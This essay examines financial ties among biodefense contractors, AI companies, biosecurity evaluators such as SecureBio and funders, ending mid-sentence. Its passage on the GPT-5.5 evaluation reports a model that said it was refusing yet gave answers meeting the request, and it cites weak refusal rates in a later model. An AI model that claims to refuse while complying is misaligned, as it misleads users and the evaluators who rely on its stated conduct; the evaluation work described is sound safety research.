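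SIGA Technologies has no such protection, because its business is TPOXX, a smallpox drug. The company's *SIGA Reports Financial Results* (2026) lists 2025 TPOXX deliveries of $79 million to the US stockpile and $6 million to one foreign customer. RTTNews' *SIGA Q4 And FY25 Revenue Declines* reports that total revenue fell from $138.7 million in 2024 to $94.6 million in 2025, and that fourth-quarter revenue fell from $81.4 million to $3.8 million. *SIGA Technologies*, by Edison Group, a research firm that has SIGA as a client, attributes similar swings in 2026 largely to the timing of government purchases. In August SIGA was still waiting for a delayed US tender.

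Bavarian Nordic, the Danish maker of JYNNEOS, also sells travel vaccines. Bavarian Nordic (2026) reported revenue of 6,244 million Danish kroner for 2025, about half of it from government preparedness sales. Demand for vaccines against mpox, a milder relative of smallpox that has caused outbreaks in many countries, raised those government sales more than 1,000 million kroner above a normal year. A natural epidemic thus raised the company's sales more than any warning about AI is known to have raised a contractor's. In August 2026 Bavarian Nordic raised its forecast for government sales that year to about 2,500 million kroner, up from an original range of 1,800 to 2,000 million.

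### What the established contractors say about AI

For a long time, companies that sell biodefenses said very little about AI. In May 2026 the Alliance for Biosecurity (2026), a coalition of drug companies and laboratories, asked Congress to include $1.4 billion for BARDA, $1 billion for BioShield purchases, $410 million for pandemic influenza and $1.588 billion for the stockpile in the next budget. It did not mention AI in its request, but cited the danger of natural and deliberate outbreaks and said that many countermeasures "lack a viable commercial market".

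Neither did Christopher Frech, the coalition's co-chair, in the published remarks from his testimony to a House subcommittee on the previous year's budget, which the Alliance for Biosecurity released. He spoke of growing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and asked for "robust and sustained federal investment". Frech is also a senior vice president at Emergent, so the coalition's silence and Emergent's are not independent evidence.

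Emergent BioSolutions' annual filing mentions AI in its description of the business only under privacy law, where the company calls its own use of AI "limited and in early stages". The chief executive's letter in the company's *Annual Report 2025* does not mention AI. SIGA Technologies (2026) told investors on its second-quarter call that "the threat of smallpox is real" and that preparing for it requires sustained government investment, an argument the company could have made unchanged in 2005.

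The lack of warnings about AI in securities filings is weak evidence, because lawyers check those filings and a company that speculated there about AI-designed plagues might have to defend the claim in court. The omission from the Alliance's request is stronger evidence. By May 2026 a warning about AI was an easy way to get a politician's attention, and a lobbyist looking for the most frightening argument would have used it.

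But a contractor can also benefit from staying silent, because fear of new AI-designed viruses might draw money away from stockpiles against anthrax and smallpox. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former officials and politicians, added AI to its list of technology priorities in July 2026. In *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the commission called for investment in AI-enabled disease surveillance, faster development of countermeasures, tracing the origin of attacks, and tests and safeguards for AI models. Little of this would help a company whose main asset is an approved vaccine for a known disease.

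On the other hand, an AI model that only taught novices what experts already know would make the old agents more dangerous, which would help Emergent's sales. The company has begun to cite AI in its publicity. In October 2025, it published a survey that it had paid Penta Group, a consultancy, to conduct (Emergent BioSolutions, 2025). The announcement quoted Andy Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, who said biological attacks might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, "especially today with the enabler of artificial intelligence". Weber also recommended stockpiling protective equipment and countermeasures.

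The survey provides almost no information about AI or the size of the risk. Its 252 respondents were government affairs executives, commentators and advocacy leaders, chosen because they follow politics closely. Sixty-five percent agreed that a biological attack on the United States was becoming more likely, and 60 percent thought the same of nuclear threats. Emergent described biological threats as "outpacing" nuclear ones, though the gap is smaller than the survey's margin of error of 6.1 points. Nearly nine in ten respondents also wanted the government to keep supporting the biodefense industry and research on medicines for known threats, and Emergent depends on such support.

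In August 2026 Emergent went further, opening a press release by naming AI and synthetic biology as part of a changing security environment (Emergent BioSolutions, 2026). The company cited an open letter in which the heads of leading AI companies asked Congress for controls on synthetic DNA. Joe Papa, Emergent's chief executive, said the letter "sends a very clear signal" that technology was transforming the threat, according to Indian Pharma Post's *Emergent warns biological threats are evolving* (2026). The release then turned to a cattle anthrax outbreak in Wyoming that had exposed several people, and to a study of Emergent's vaccine in treating them.

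AI executives issued a warning letter in June, and Emergent, a contractor, quoted it in August. Emergent was amplifying a warning that others had already given. Its endorsement adds nothing to the evidence, because it relies on the letter.

Emergent does draw attention to biological threats in general. In 2023 it supported the crisis simulations behind FP Analytics' *Battling Biothreats* (2023). The report's foreword, by two former senators, urged governments not to let "pandemic fatigue" stop reform. Emergent's annual filing describes communications in 2025 meant to "elevate awareness of biological threats". The company has long advertised the danger its products address, as makers of burglar alarms do, and it recently began citing AI as part of that danger.

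### Startups that depend on the AI threat

Newer firms have closer ties to AI. In November 2025 OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a startup that wants defenses to improve at least as fast as AI's ability to help attackers. According to TechInformed, the startup plans to map the biological threats that AI makes possible and prepare countermeasures in advance, using AI models and automated laboratories. A month earlier OpenAI had backed Valthos, a New York company that makes biosecurity software.

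Unlike Emergent, which could sell anthrax vaccine if chatbots had never existed, Red Queen Bio would struggle to explain its purpose without them. Its eventual customers are probably still governments, since a countermeasure against a virus that nobody has yet released has no private market, just as anthrax vaccine has none. The startup will need governments to share its view of the risk, or AI companies to pay for its work. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised Red Queen Bio on the deal, says the startup works with frontier AI companies to identify emerging risks. Red Queen Bio is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. That gives them some freedom to turn down business, but the company still needs revenue.

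Some of OpenAI's leaders also had a personal financial interest in the deal. Red Queen Bio came out of Helix Nano, a company developing mRNA medicines. In *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons*, Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Nicole Seligman, a board member, had already invested in Helix Nano and would therefore receive shares in the new company. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had an indirect stake that OpenAI valued at less than $2,500. OpenAI said these executives took no part in approving the investment, and that its chief compliance officer and directors without a conflict had reviewed and approved it.

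This is the standard remedy, and it addresses shareholders' concern about whether Altman used OpenAI's money to help himself. It does less to show whether his statements about biological risk are impartial, because he keeps the shares while he makes them. Reuters gave no value for his stake or Seligman's. Altman's stake is unlikely to matter much to him, since his reputation and influence depend on OpenAI. A deal with Microsoft had recently valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and the $15 million round, to which others also contributed, was about 0.003 percent of that.

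Helix Nano's earlier work may be a more important conflict. Kwon told Reuters that Helix Nano had helped OpenAI create tests of the biological risks of AI. Some of the people who helped measure the danger then founded a business that depends on the danger being real. Hannu Rajaniemi, a co-founder, said that the team decided to start on defenses because biological capabilities were "advancing faster than we anticipated". If that is right, they believed in the danger before they had a stake in it, and Red Queen Bio is an example of selection. Red Queen Bio's investors evidently expect someone to buy its products, but governments might do that even if the risk turned out to be small.

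Kwon said OpenAI wanted to strengthen the whole system of defenses and that "more technology" was among the best ways to reduce the risk. OpenAI has much more at stake in that claim than in any one startup, because if defenses can keep pace with AI, there is less reason to slow AI down.

### OpenAI as a supplier of biodefense

OpenAI is now entering the market itself. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and medicine, and in May it announced Rosalind Biodefense, a program that gives approved developers of defenses access to such models. In June, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out a broader plan to give vetted institutions stronger models, help them develop countermeasures, diagnostics and early-warning systems, and measure whether these efforts worked. The company has opened a separate route for government users. Approved users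 may not use the models for dangerous gain-of-function research, as the president's 2025 order defines it.

In its plan, OpenAI also asks governments to pay for places to test AI tools, support manufacturing capacity, "modernize" the way they buy, and connect AI to their existing health and defense programs. A government that took this advice would spend part of its biodefense budget on the kind of product OpenAI sells. Emergent and the Alliance also ask for public money, but they want it for development, stockpiles and long contracts, so sellers of defenses do not all have the same interests.

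OpenAI uses calmer language than a company trying to sell through fear would. It acknowledges in its plan that many biological dangers have causes unrelated to AI, such as ecological change and global travel, and that progress depends on laboratories, factories and clinics. This moderation suits an AI company, which needs the risk to look both real and manageable.

The central argument of OpenAI's plan is that defenders should have the best tools "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm". There is a good case for this. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the leading ones, so withholding biological help from vaccine developers would handicap them without stopping a determined attacker for long. The weakness is that defenders may still be too slow. AI may shorten vaccine design to days, but people must still test, make and distribute the vaccine,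 and an attacker doesn't have to wait for a clinical trial. OpenAI addresses this only by asking governments to strengthen manufacturing and delivery.

The company's work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons, began earlier. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes tests that started in July 2024. People asked GPT-4o, then a leading model, for help with standard laboratory tasks such as keeping cells alive, separating the parts of a sample in a centrifuge and inserting foreign genes into an organism. The tests served both to promote useful science and to understand the risks. Pannu and colleagues, who worked at Johns Hopkins University and RAND, argued that much more testing was needed.

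OpenAI's 2026 plan lists national laboratories among the defenders who should use its models and the partners who should help check its results. The same laboratory could therefore be both a customer and an examiner. Los Alamos could manage both roles better than a small consultancy could, since the federal government pays for most of its work. Its scientists might still hesitate to embarrass a company whose best models they want to keep using. The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio, which also tests models, raises a similar problem.

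### The June 2026 letter on synthetic DNA

The open letter that Emergent quoted, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, is a better test of how stakes affect people's positions, because its signers have very different stakes. Scientists can order DNA online and receive it by post. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check whether customers who request a worrying sequence have a legitimate reason. American suppliers do this voluntarily. The letter asked legislators to make screening compulsory, both for orders of DNA and RNA and for the machines that make them.

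The Foundation for American Innovation (2026), a think tank that helped organize the letter, lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signers, along with Nobel laureates, security experts and American DNA manufacturers. The manufacturers included Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, according to the *Wired* article *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Letter to Prevent AI-Developed Biological Weapons*. Both companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have voluntarily screened DNA orders since 2009.

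The signers warned of "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that had kept malicious people from getting biological weapons. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who signed, told *Wired* that AI tools can help a buyer find suppliers that do not screen and evade screening by those that do. His second point is a problem for the proposal, because a law requiring only today's screening methods might soon be out of date.

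The AI executives who signed were acting partly against their own interest, because telling Congress that products like theirs may help people make weapons invites regulation of those products. But the remedy they asked for, making DNA sellers check their customers, would burden another industry and cost AI companies nothing. It would also make it harder to turn a chatbot's advice into a pathogen, and if something still went wrong, some of the blame would fall on whoever shipped the DNA.

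This cynical reading does not fit Anthropic well. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic proposed in the same month that developers of frontier models be required to test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. A company that only wanted to shift the burden to others would not have volunteered for that, although a leading developer may find such duties easier to bear than its smaller rivals would.

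### Who would pay for DNA screening

Williams (2026) reports in *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* that the proposed federal Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would require companies that sell DNA to screen customers and orders and to keep records for investigators. The companies would pay for the screening first, and the biologists who buy their DNA would then face higher prices and delays.

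| Group | Likely cost of a mandate | Likely benefit |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | None directly | A safeguard outside their own models |
| DNA makers that already screen | Adjustments to existing systems | Rivals lose a price advantage |
| DNA makers that do not screen | Software, staff and some lost customers | Clear rules, less risk of supplying an attacker |
| Laboratories that buy DNA | Somewhat higher prices, occasional delays | Less risk of a scandal that closes down research |
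| Government | Audits and enforcement | A harder route to a weapon |

A screening mandate would require little change from Twist Bioscience. In October 2024, the company attested that it met every requirement of the federal screening framework of the time (Twist Bioscience, 2024). It already checked sequences and customers, reported suspicious orders and kept records. Competitors that skip these steps would have to change more.

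Suppose screening adds $2 to the cost of an order that otherwise sells for $100. A company that screens must charge $102 or accept a smaller profit, while a careless rival can sell at $100 and will also attract customers who dislike questions. Once the law makes both companies screen, screening no longer puts the careful one at a disadvantage. But if screening costs a large company $2 an order and a small one $6, the law gives the large company a new advantage. Economists call the deliberate pursuit of such an advantage "raising rivals' costs."

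In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) respond to this suspicion by arguing that a uniform mandate would put all suppliers on an equal footing and that free, open-source screening software has greatly reduced the cost of complying. Free software makes the $6 case less likely, though suppliers must still pay someone to look into flagged orders. None of the three works for a DNA manufacturer. Hovde and Weathers work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on AI policy, and Franz is at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually skeptical of regulation.

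They also cite a UK analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and they expect a broadly similar result in the United States. Any such figure depends on an assumption about how likely an attack is, and the specialists disagree about that. But if the benefits are proportional to the chance of an attack, screening would still pay for itself if the true chance were only 29 percent of the assumed one. Someone who thinks AI has changed little could therefore support the mandate, especially as the proposal is much older than chatbots. The letter's signers point out that people have recognized the danger of mail-order DNA for more than two decades.

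Commercial interest and public benefit probably coincide here, since a law that stops a rival from selling dangerous sequences to strangers would help both Twist and the public. People with nothing to sell also want the law. Christine Wormuth, the president of the nonprofit NTI, signed because she considers screening a practical way to reduce a growing risk. The biologists who signed will have to wait longer for their orders. Their support is better evidence for the mandate than Twist's, because Twist had a financial reason to support it.

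Twist's interest is more likely to affect the details of the law than the case for having one. An established supplier would presumably prefer rules that match its present system and would have less reason to want frequent inspections. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, one of the signers argues for a single federal standard with audits and penalties, and says that a rule without them amounts to voluntary guidance. The extent to which the DNA manufacturers support audits of their own screening will be better evidence of their motives than their signatures are.

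## Job moves, paid evaluations and grants between biosecurity and AI companies

AI companies now pay well for the expertise of biosecurity specialists, who have no vaccines or DNA to sell. The companies hire some of these specialists and pay nonprofit groups to test new models, and a foundation with close ties to OpenAI funds work on outbreaks. The field is small enough that a group may test a company's model while asking that company's foundation for money.

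### Who has moved where

Anjali Gopal made the clearest move into a frontier AI company. *Ms Anjali Gopal*, a profile by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes her as a bioengineer with a Berkeley doctorate who was then a research scientist at MIT. She had studied how to find new pathogens in wastewater and, at the height of the Covid-19 pandemic, how to reuse protective equipment safely. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, she also co-led the AI project at the nonprofit SecureBio and then moved to Anthropic.

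Before the move, Gopal led a 2023 SecureBio paper warning that releasing the weights of future language models, the files that let anyone run and alter a model, would widen access to pandemic agents. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, on President Biden's 2023 executive order, she, Esvelt and Jeyapragasan also recommended rigorous tests of models before release, identity checks on customers, and guidelines for specialized biological design tools.

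These opinions suited Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, tests its models before release and wants to verify who its biology users are. She held them before she worked there, as one would expect if the company hires or attracts people who already agree with it. Her work on wastewater and masks suggests that she was concerned about pandemics even earlier. A researcher would need later statements in her own name to see whether her views changed after she joined, but Anthropic mostly publishes its biology findings as a company. She may also have influenced Anthropic, since a specialist who joins a company to promote identity checks may persuade it to adopt them.

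Most of the other documented moves involve evaluators, funders and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

| Person | Earlier post | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Anjali Gopal | SecureBio and MIT | Anthropic |
| Seth Donoughe | Director of SecureBio's AI group | RAND, while advising SecureBio |
| Jacob Trefethen | Grantmaker at Coefficient Giving | OpenAI Foundation, life sciences |
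| Wojciech Zaremba | Co-founder of OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience |
| Yo Shavit | National security policy at OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation |
| Jaime Yassif | Biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy | Vice president at NTI, then a private firm |

Only Gopal moved from a biosecurity group to an AI company, so these cases cannot show how common such moves are or how they affect people's opinions. AI companies do not publish lists of where their biosecurity staff worked before, and outsiders learn of moves one at a time. Upstarts Media notes that the companies already employ former government agents and counterterrorism experts.

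Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long been the main private funder of biosecurity. Trefethen oversaw more than $500 million in grants there, according to Granted AI. People who once applied to Trefethen for those grants may now apply to Trefethen at another foundation, which has a large financial interest in OpenAI.

Donoughe left for RAND rather than an AI company, and his former colleagues have apparently made similar choices. In Donoughe's farewell post, his colleague Ben Mueller wrote that the whole AI team had resisted joining a biotech or AI firm "in pursuit of riches". Mueller had reason to praise the staff, and he was describing only those who stayed. If the people most comfortable with AI companies leave for them, the remaining evaluators will be more critical than the group SecureBio first recruited. Opinion at SecureBio and at the companies would then diverge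 further, even if no one changed their mind.

### Pay and job advertisements

OpenAI offered up to $455,000 a year for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, according to The Jerusalem Post, citing the BBC. Upstarts Media found an ad, possibly for the same job, offering more than $460,000 plus equity. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* later gave the base salary as up to $445,000. Anthropic's *Research/Engineer Scientist, CBRN (Bio/Chem)* (2025) offered $280,000 to $340,000 for research on biological and chemical dangers.

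A postdoctoral researcher on the NIH scale starts at a little over $60,000. The AI jobs require more experience, which explains part of the pay gap. But a biologist who took one would face a substantial pay cut to go back, and equity would also give them a financial stake in the company's growth.

High pay is compatible with all three routes from stake to opinion: selection, gradual influence and strategic speech. Job advertisements give better clues about which route is involved. An OpenAI advertisement for a biosecurity policy manager asks for people who "care deeply" about enabling beneficial biology while preventing catastrophic misuse. A biologist who thinks AI adds nothing to the danger could hardly claim this sincerely, and one who wants the models withdrawn would be a poor fit. Successful applicants therefore probably believe, before they start, that the risk is real and that a company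 can manage it.

Biosecurity specialists who join AI companies work for people with strong opinions about biological risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that biological attacks worry him most, as The Next Web reports. An employee who came to doubt the danger would be disagreeing with him about why their own team exists. This pressure could gradually change employees' views, but nobody has published the evidence that would show whether it does, which would require asking employees repeatedly and privately for their estimates of the risk.

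Some employees' jobs include public persuasion. In a job advertisement for its red team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, Anthropic lists briefing governments and other laboratories among the duties and says that clear demonstrations can help identify effective policies. In another, it seeks someone to turn its research on models' biological abilities into policy proposals and to lead its biotechnology strategy toward federal officials, allied governments and regulators, who would know that this person works for Anthropic.

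Governments may find it harder to spot OpenAI's influence on outside advisers than on its own employees. OpenAI says it worked with leading experts on biosecurity, biological weapons and bioterrorism to shape its account of the threat, and those experts may keep their university or think tank titles. A government that consults an OpenAI employee, an OpenAI consultant and a nonprofit with OpenAI funding hears from three sources whose errors may be closely correlated.

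Of the three routes, selection has the best support, from one career and the wording of some advertisements.

### How SecureBio came to test models

SecureBio already had a plan to delay, detect and defend against pandemics before it started its AI program, according to *Call notes with SecureBio*, a donor adviser's record of a conversation in January 2024. Mueller writes that the AI program started in response to demand from frontier AI companies, which wanted help understanding what their models could do in biology.

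Its first success was the Virology Capabilities Test, on which leading models outscore virologists. The AI industry's Frontier Model Forum gave what Mueller calls "generous support". Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a further $37,000 to measure how well experts do on the test.

The industry thus helped pay for a test that produced an alarming result. That result is not good evidence that the funding had no influence, because companies also have a reason to want high scores. A high score is a warning to governments, but it also helps advertise the model to laboratories by showing that it knows a lot of biology. Anthropic has used the test to show that within a year Claude went from trailing world-class experts to comfortably beating them.

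According to Mueller, all the frontier AI companies and the major government AI agencies now work with SecureBio's AI group. The group also builds tools to remove the most dangerous biological abilities from models while keeping the useful ones. Because it both looks for dangerous abilities and supplies a remedy, it has an additional reason to find them.

The company whose model SecureBio tests typically pays for the evaluation, and OpenAI covered the costs for GPT-5.5. SecureBio has published rules to limit the effect. In them, SecureBio promises that:

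- no payment will depend on the results, and public reports will disclose whether a company paid;
- SecureBio will choose the methods and control the analysis and the public write-up;
- developers may see a report in advance and ask for confidential business information to be removed, but may not remove unfavorable findings;
- SecureBio will keep some questions private and give developers only summary scores, so that they cannot tune a model to the test.

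If SecureBio follows these rules, a client cannot buy a favorable result or delete a bad one, but it can still decline to invite SecureBio next time. The rules build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which SecureBio helped write, so the evaluators are largely regulating themselves. Apollo Research, another evaluator, describes its own policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo wants the field to model itself on larger, established industries. In financial auditing, for example, the client also pays, but the law requires large companies to have an auditor.

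### The OpenAI Foundation's grant

In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio's other division, Detection. Detection sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without choosing target pathogens in advance, so it may find an engineered pathogen that no one knew to look for. SecureBio plans to use the money over a year to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three and to collect swabs in three more cities. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* lists a $3.43 million grant for the same program in February 2025, about one fifth as much.

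The talks began in May 2025 with Yo Shavit, who then worked for OpenAI. When the head of Detection shared notes of the first call, colleagues mainly replied that OpenAI might start by not making models that could help people create pandemics. Shavit and Zaremba later moved to the foundation, where the discussions continued. The foundation is legally separate from OpenAI, but its endowment is its stake in the company, and the two boards are almost identical.

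The head of Detection has written that he feared "a subtle drift towards being more generous" in SecureBio's evaluations, though he did not expect anyone to ask for a favorable one. He saw the same problem in donations from Anthropic employees, because SecureBio tests Anthropic's models too. Someone influenced this gradually might not notice it. He asked readers to point out any SecureBio work that was unfairly kind to either company, or unfairly harsh because its staff had overcorrected.

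SecureBio keeps the grant in a separate account and may spend it only on Detection. Detection and the AI group have different leaders and budgets, and nobody in Detection reviews the AI group's evaluations before publication. The grant does not limit what anyone at SecureBio may say. The head of Detection promised to speak publicly, and to resign if necessary, should anyone use the money to pressure the AI group.

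These precautions deal well with direct pressure, but the AI group's most alarming results still help Detection raise money, regardless of who controls the accounts. When SecureBio announced the grant, it justified faster detection partly by pointing out that frontier models now outscore every human expert it has tested.

Another weakness is that the grant lasts only one year. A critic told the head of Detection that several years of funding would be a better sign of independence. He replied that SecureBio had asked for only one year, and that this might have been a mistake. Detection will therefore need a renewal or another donor at about the time the AI group is testing OpenAI's next models.

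His largest concern was that OpenAI could cite the foundation's grant as proof that it was addressing the risk, and so escape pressure for more costly measures. He thought the benefits of detection outweighed this concern. OpenAI had already made earlier warning systems one of the five pillars of its biodefense plan, so it could easily present the grant as progress on that plan.

### The GPT-5.5 evaluation

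The head of Detection offered the AI group's April 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.5 as the best evidence of independence. When the group published it, its leaders knew that the grant talks had gone on for months and looked promising, but that the foundation had not decided.

SecureBio had access to two early versions of the model from April 2 to April 9, with OpenAI's external content filters switched off. The later version scored 52.0 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than the score of any expert who had taken it. Three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours questioning the models by hand.

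The most damaging finding was that the model sometimes said it could not help, suggested a safer task, and then gave an answer that also satisfied the original request. On one planning task it said it was refusing in every run, yet many of its answers still met several of the success criteria. The evaluators saw similar behavior in other tests and in their own conversations with the model.

The head of Detection later called the safeguards on these tests "illusory". The evaluation is milder, with a summary that reports "relatively robust refusals and redirections" but adds that differently worded prompts could weaken them. The full description of refusals that contained answers appears well into the results. This resembles, in a small way, the Cochrane finding that the conclusions of company-funded studies agreed less often with their own results.

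It may also be a fair summary. The biologists' conversations with the models went better than some of the automated tasks, and ordinary users would face the filters that OpenAI had turned off. The summary still warns that SecureBio had not systematically tested attempts to defeat the safeguards and that the model's help to expert planners "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

One critical evaluation is weak evidence against drift, because an evaluator who had drifted somewhat would probably publish it too. Suppose a fully independent evaluator would report a finding like this in 19 of 20 cases and a mildly influenced one in 15 of 20. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of full independence from 50 percent to 56 percent (19/34). These figures are invented, but any plausible ones would change the probability only modestly, since suppressing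 such a clear result would take strong bias.

SecureBio also chose the example. Shavit had told SecureBio that the foundation did not want to influence its evaluations and wished to review its policies on independence. In April, a soft report on GPT-5.5 could have embarrassed the foundation and put the grant at risk, so publishing honest criticism may also have been in SecureBio's interest.

A better test would compare SecureBio's judgments, across many models, with those of evaluators the companies do not pay. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 may allow one such comparison, since it includes evaluations by both SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If SecureBio were repeatedly more lenient than the government on the same models, that would be good evidence of bias.

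For now, differences in method would confuse the comparison. NTI (2026) has convened evaluators from China, Europe and the United States because their findings on the same model can seem inconsistent when they have tested it in different ways. SecureBio gives the project technical advice. NTI says that none of the evaluations directly measures biological risk. They measure what a model can do, whether its safeguards work, or how much it helps people, and a client or donor can easily mistake these results for a measure of risk.

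### Two pressures on a paid evaluator

A paid evaluator has to find enough risk that companies order another test and donors keep giving, without offending the client so badly that it hires someone else next time.

The head of Detection worries far more about access than about fees. AI companies decide who may test a model before release and on what terms. He has the impression that they commonly give evaluators only a short time, or only a version with its safeguards on, which hides what the model could do without them. An evaluator that refused all company money would still depend on the companies for access, so he would like governments to require companies to provide it, with official rules on which payments are acceptable.

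The two pressures need not cancel out, because they affect different findings. A report that a model knows more virology than any expert creates demand for further tests and flatters the developer. A report that the developer's safeguards fail is more embarrassing. A biased evaluator might therefore stress a model's capabilities and play down the failures of its safeguards, although a developer may also dislike a high capability score if it triggers expensive precautions.

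GPT-5.5 fits this pattern loosely, since the summary emphasizes the scores more than the weak refusals. SecureBio's next evaluation, the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, fits less well. It covers a model that OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026. The model scored higher than any earlier model on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, but it refused only 66 percent of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent.

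SecureBio published that figure in a short public summary, in which it also thanked OpenAI's Preparedness Team for the opportunity and said it looked forward to more work with frontier companies. This doesn't show whether the analysis was sound, but SecureBio needs OpenAI's permission to do the next one.

Commentators who receive grants may face a weaker version of the same pressures. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI's "thoughtful, proactive approach". Teran was a consultant to NTI, which has received an OpenAI grant. The praise seems to have come before the grant, which OpenAI announced after releasing ChatGPT Agent in July 2025.

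The sum was also small. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* reports that NTI was one of 14 recipients of grants totaling $1 million, an average of about $71,000, though NTI's share was unclear. Each recipient could also receive up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. Credits cost the company less than their face value and get researchers used to its products. Even so, the case is weak evidence that OpenAI bought a favorable review.

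### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's grants

Critics were accusing biosecurity funders of paying for alarmist research well before the OpenAI Foundation entered the field. In late 2023 *Propaganda or Science*, written under a pseudonym, followed up every citation about biological risk in a policy paper on whether developers should release the weights of highly capable models. The policy paper came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. *Propaganda or Science* reported that almost all the papers it judged weak had funding from Open Philanthropy.

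The essay mainly criticized the experiments' design. In one widely cited exercise, students without scientific training used chatbots to look for ways to cause a pandemic, and the chatbots supplied some relevant information. No comparison group tried the same task with a search engine. In the follow-up paper that Gopal led, SecureBio researchers gave participants a modified open model but again had no comparison group working without it. Neither experiment could therefore show whether the models gave any uplift.

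This objection holds no matter who paid. To explain the funding pattern, the author suggested that Open Philanthropy might have wanted to know the truth and funded poor experiments by mistake, or might have wanted citations to support a policy it already favored. The author allowed that the truth might lie in between.

A co-author of the follow-up paper accepted much of the criticism. The researcher wrote that a comparison with Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the team had discussed one but decided against it. The researcher also agreed that the paper did not show that open models of the time significantly increased the risk.

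In the reply, the researcher defended the paper's claim about future models, arguing that language models are useful because they act as cheap expert tutors, so it matters little that the facts are already in a library. The researcher invited skeptics to bet that language models would have almost no effect on ordinary biological research within three to ten years. The models' progress since 2023 has supported the researcher on this point. But the argument did not depend on the experiment, and that was the essay's complaint.

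Readers also found mistakes in the essay. Its author had described the policy paper as an argument for banning powerful open models, but the paper explicitly did not claim that existing models were too risky, and it asked developers to assess each new one. The author conceded that they should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models. The author also wrote that funding for the organizations behind the citations totaled "at least tens of millions of dollars", but the sums listed add up to about $11 million. About $9 million of that went to two organizations that had not run either experiment.

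Open Philanthropy also funded skeptical work, which a funder that wanted only alarming results would not have done. This is the strongest reply to the charge that it bought the science. One paper it funded argued that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk, because the limiting steps depended on real-world data and logistics that neither AI nor biotechnology would change. The essay itself recommended a paper on the practical obstacles to biological weapons, written by a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

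These examples show that grantees don't all have to take the same position, but the funder may still favor one side. It could support one skeptic for every ten alarmed researchers and still bias the literature toward alarm. Grantees' accounts suggest that any such influence comes from choosing whom to fund rather than from giving instructions. An employee of another research organization funded by Open Philanthropy recalled only one occasion in a year and a half when the funder had asked for specific work. Grantees have a reason to defend their funder, but a foundation that picks people who share its concerns doesn't need to tell them what to write.

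The funding pattern the essay describes is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose Open Philanthropy had funded 80 of 100 papers on a subject, and a quarter of the papers were weak regardless of who paid. It would then have funded 20 of the 25 weak papers, even though its money made none of them worse. To show an effect, the author would have needed to count the good papers too, and compare the papers Open Philanthropy funded with those that had other funders.

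A SecureBio employee, who disclosed the link to Open Philanthropy, pointed out that biosecurity researchers sometimes keep their best evidence private for safety reasons. Their published arguments then look weaker than their actual reasons, and nobody outside can correct a mistake. The essay's author answered that an organization seeking new laws based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning and funding, and should pay critics to work with it. That seems right, and paying critics would have cost little compared with the grants in dispute. *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, another contribution from 2023, noted that RAND and Gryphon Scientific were already writing up an experiment that included the missing comparison group.

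### How concentrated the money is

Open Philanthropy was an important early funder of biosecurity. Jaime Yassif recommended and managed about $40 million of its biosecurity grants, which "rebuilt the field", according to NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*. The money paid for new programs at leading think tanks and for training new specialists. People whose first fellowship came from a funder may share its outlook long after the grant ends.

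Nobody publishes a full account of who pays for biosecurity, and the answer depends on what is counted. Governments account for most biodefense spending overall. The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million is about 0.4 percent of the roughly $4.4 billion the Alliance for Biosecurity requested from Congress in a single budget. But most of the requested money would buy or develop products, and little would support independent groups that study AI and biology.

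SecureBio's grants give some idea of how concentrated funding is among those groups. Open Philanthropy lists three grants to SecureBio, of $4 million over three years, $3.43 million and $570,000. With the $37,000 for testing experts, they total about $8 million. The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million brings the total from the two funders to $25.2 million, 68 percent of it from the OpenAI Foundation.

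Economists convert such shares into an equivalent number of equal-sized funders by squaring each share, adding the squares and dividing one by the total:

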